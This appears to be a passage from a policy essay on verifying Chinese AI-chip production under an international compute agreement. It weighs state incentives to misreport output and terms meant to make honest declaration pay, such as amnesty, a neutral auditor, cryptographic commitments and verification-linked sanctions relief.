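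Allied statisticians used the method on captured German tanks in the Second World War. They estimated that Germany made 327 tanks in August 1942, while the ordinary intelligence estimate was about 1,550. German records later showed that the true number was 342.

Unlike the Germans, Huawei would know that outsiders were studying its serial numbers, and it could skip numbers to make its output look larger or use a second series to make it look smaller. Even without deception, the sample might not be random. Huawei exports few Ascend chips, so outsiders would probably find mostly older ones on the resale market and underestimate recent production.

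An agreement could avoid some of these problems by having the inspectorate issue the numbers. Any chip found without a valid number would then be evidence of undeclared production. Inspectors would still have to find these chips, and a producer would presumably keep them out of the data centres that inspectors visited.

### How a production cap changes the motive

Suppose an agreement limits each country's annual production to 80% of its declared baseline, and China makes 1 million chips a year. An honest declaration would force it to cut production to 800,000. If it declared 1.25 million, it could keep making 1 million. Once the baseline is fixed, the incentive is to understate output, because a producer with a limit of 800,000 can gain by making 1 million and declaring 800,000.

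| Stage | What the figure affects | Tempting lie | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before negotiations | American export controls | Either | None that China has to accept |
| Setting the cap | Future production limit | Overstatement | Counting and opening chips |
| Under the cap | Whether China is complying | Understatement | Reconciling inputs |
| Renegotiation | Next production limit | Overstatement of capacity | Test run |

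An early overstatement can also help hide later production. If a register lists 250,000 chips that don't exist, the producer can make 250,000 in secret and give them the unused serial numbers. Or it can report the imaginary chips as worn out and ask to replace them. The limits in Scher and colleagues' draft are meant to allow the replacement of ageing chips. If chips lasted four years, a country with 2 million could make 500,000 replacements a year, or 600,000 if it claimed to have 2.4 million.

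Inspectors should therefore count most carefully at the start, when a producer is tempted to overstate its output, which is easier to catch than understating it. The agreement could count only chips that inspectors have seen toward the baseline. With a cap at 80% of the baseline, a producer that hid 200,000 of its baseline year's chips in a secret warehouse would lose the right to make 160,000 chips a year, or 800,000 over five years. This would give producers a reason to show inspectors chips they might otherwise hide. Inspectors would also have to open some of the chips to check for TSMC dies.

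China would probably not admit inspectors before it knew what the agreement would offer. The two sides could sign the agreement with a provisional cap and adjust it after the first count. Basing the cap on output from an earlier year would stop China from gaining by raising production before the count.

### Terms meant to make honesty pay

Better inspections make lying riskier but don't change the motives for it. Several possible terms are meant to change those motives, but each has a serious drawback.

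#### Use restrictions

A use restriction would keep declared figures out of export-control decisions only if American officials could ignore what they had read. That would be difficult under Scher and colleagues' draft. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need the consent of both the United States and China, based on the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. To judge that risk, American officials would have to consider China's production capacity, which a use restriction would forbid.

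Under a cap, Washington needs to know only whether output is below the limit, so the producer could tell it less and let an independent auditor check the exact figure without passing it on. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. With a cryptographic commitment, for example, the producer combines its monthly record with a long random number, puts them through a function that produces a short code, and gives the code to inspectors. They can't work out the record from the code, but if the producer later reveals the record and the random number, they can run the function again and confirm that the record hasn't changed.

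According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin proposed such commitments in 1990 for declarations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, and later researchers suggested them for disclosing treaty declarations in phases. A chip producer could reveal its wafer counts immediately and its suppliers' names years later, when they mattered less. The method would prevent the producer from rewriting its records but could not show that the original records were true.

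Another reply is to restrict what Washington does rather than what it knows. Washington could agree not to impose new controls on declared plants for a fixed period. China could easily see whether Washington kept this promise, but the president could not bind Congress to it.

The harm the information could do also depends on what Washington already knows. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection does not reduce a state's security if foreign intelligence has already discovered everything it would reveal. American officials have several estimates of Huawei's total output, so an exact figure might change their views only slightly. A use restriction combined with limited disclosure therefore seems more promising for totals than for the names of suppliers, which Washington could act on at once.

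#### Amnesty for earlier false statements

An amnesty would let China make an honest first declaration without punishment for what it revealed. But it would favor companies that broke the rules over those that obeyed them, and companies might break the next set of rules in the hope of another amnesty.

A short deadline would reduce this problem. The amnesty could cover only what China declared in the first 120 days, the period that Scher and colleagues allow for the first register. Anything left out would remain punishable, so the amnesty would also give China a reason to be thorough.

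The amnesty would have to protect suppliers too. If Huawei could safely admit to having 2.9 million TSMC dies but doing so exposed TSMC or a middleman to a large fine, Huawei would still have reason to hide where the dies came from. Washington might find it hard to pardon a foreign company that had helped Huawei evade US export controls, but it could accept a declaration that the dies were made outside China without asking who supplied them.

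#### Relief tied to verified figures

Washington could relax some controls each time inspectors verified China's figures. The relief would have to be worth at least as much to China as hiding output. It should not depend on whether the verified figure was high or low, because that would give China a new reason to misreport.

Sanctions relief could increase the output Washington is trying to limit. If Washington allowed SMIC to buy new lithography machines, it could not take them back after discovering a false report. Memory and maintenance would be safer to offer, because Washington could later cut off the supply. If the MATCH Act becomes law in its softened form, Washington could permit servicing for three months at a time and renew the permission after each successful inspection.

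China would object that Washington could invent discrepancies to avoid giving relief. An independent auditor would therefore have to decide whether the accounts balanced, and relief would have to follow automatically if they did. Short periods also help, because China would gain much less from a lie that inspectors noticed after three months than from one that lasted a year.

#### Reciprocal declarations

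China would be more likely to accept inspections if the United States made similar declarations. The two Cold War superpowers exchanged declarations about more dangerous secrets. Baker notes that they agreed to tell each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

The exchange would be less equal for chips. Nvidia relies on TSMC's plants in Taiwan for most of its production, and its sales are largely public, so Beijing might learn little from an American declaration. A Chinese declaration could reveal which machines and parts SMIC could not replace. The United States could offset some of this imbalance by declaring the chips in its data centres, which Beijing probably knows less about. Scher and colleagues suggest that the plants in Taiwan be covered by copying the nuclear arrangement, under which inspectors visit Taiwanese facilities although Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation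 Treaty.

American declarations might make an agreement politically acceptable in Beijing, and they would give China information that it would stop receiving if the agreement collapsed. China would still have reasons to understate its output.

#### A neutral auditor

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral third-party authorities and ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets. These measures are meant to ensure that nobody has tampered with a chip's design or manufacture, but inspectors who count output would need similar access.

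The auditor might still depend on the United States to find hidden production. If chip inspectors relied on intelligence tips as much as nuclear inspectors did, most of their tips about China would come from the government that had sanctioned it. Washington could also use tips to send inspectors to a supplier it wanted to know more about. The agreement could limit the number of inspections based on tips and let the auditor report only whether it had found a violation. Inspectors might leak what they saw anyway, particularly if they later went to work for a government or a toolmaker.

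### One possible design

These terms are more useful in combination, since each can make up for some of the others' weaknesses. A workable agreement might look like this:

1. The two governments negotiate a fixed cap in H100-equivalents instead of calculating it from declared output. China gains nothing by inflating its baseline, and it can't get round the cap by making fewer but more powerful chips.
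2. In the first 120 days, China registers its chips, its working and failed dies, and its stocks of memory. An amnesty covers everything on the register. China says which dies are foreign but does not name the suppliers.
3. An auditor from a third country, acceptable to both sides, issues serial numbers and reconciles wafers, scrap, memory and packaging. The detailed records stay in China.
4. Every three months, the auditor tells Washington only whether the accounts balance and whether output is below the cap.
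5. If the answer to both is yes, China automatically receives the same fixed amount of memory and another three months of maintenance permits.
6. If Washington imposes new controls on the declared plants, China may suspend inspections until it lifts them.

The United States would make equivalent declarations about its own chips. The auditor could also carry out a few surprise inspections a year.

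Under these rules, a producer below the cap would have little reason to overstate or understate its output, because the figure would not change its relief and Washington would never see it. A producer above the cap would still want to hide the excess, so the auditor could focus on understatement. SMIC could still secretly move 1,000 wafers a month from phone chips to Ascend, but it would have to hide the transfer from people watching the same production lines every day.

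The weakest point is the promise not to impose new controls. If Washington broke it, China could respond only by suspending inspections, and would then lose the memory and the maintenance permits. As long as SMIC needed these more than Washington needed the auditor's reports, Congress could tighten controls and expect China to accept it. China's threat would become more believable as it learned to make its own memory and maintain its own machines, but by then it would have less need for American relief. The design might therefore work only while China still needed foreign supplies and Washington was worried enough about losing the inspections to keep its word.
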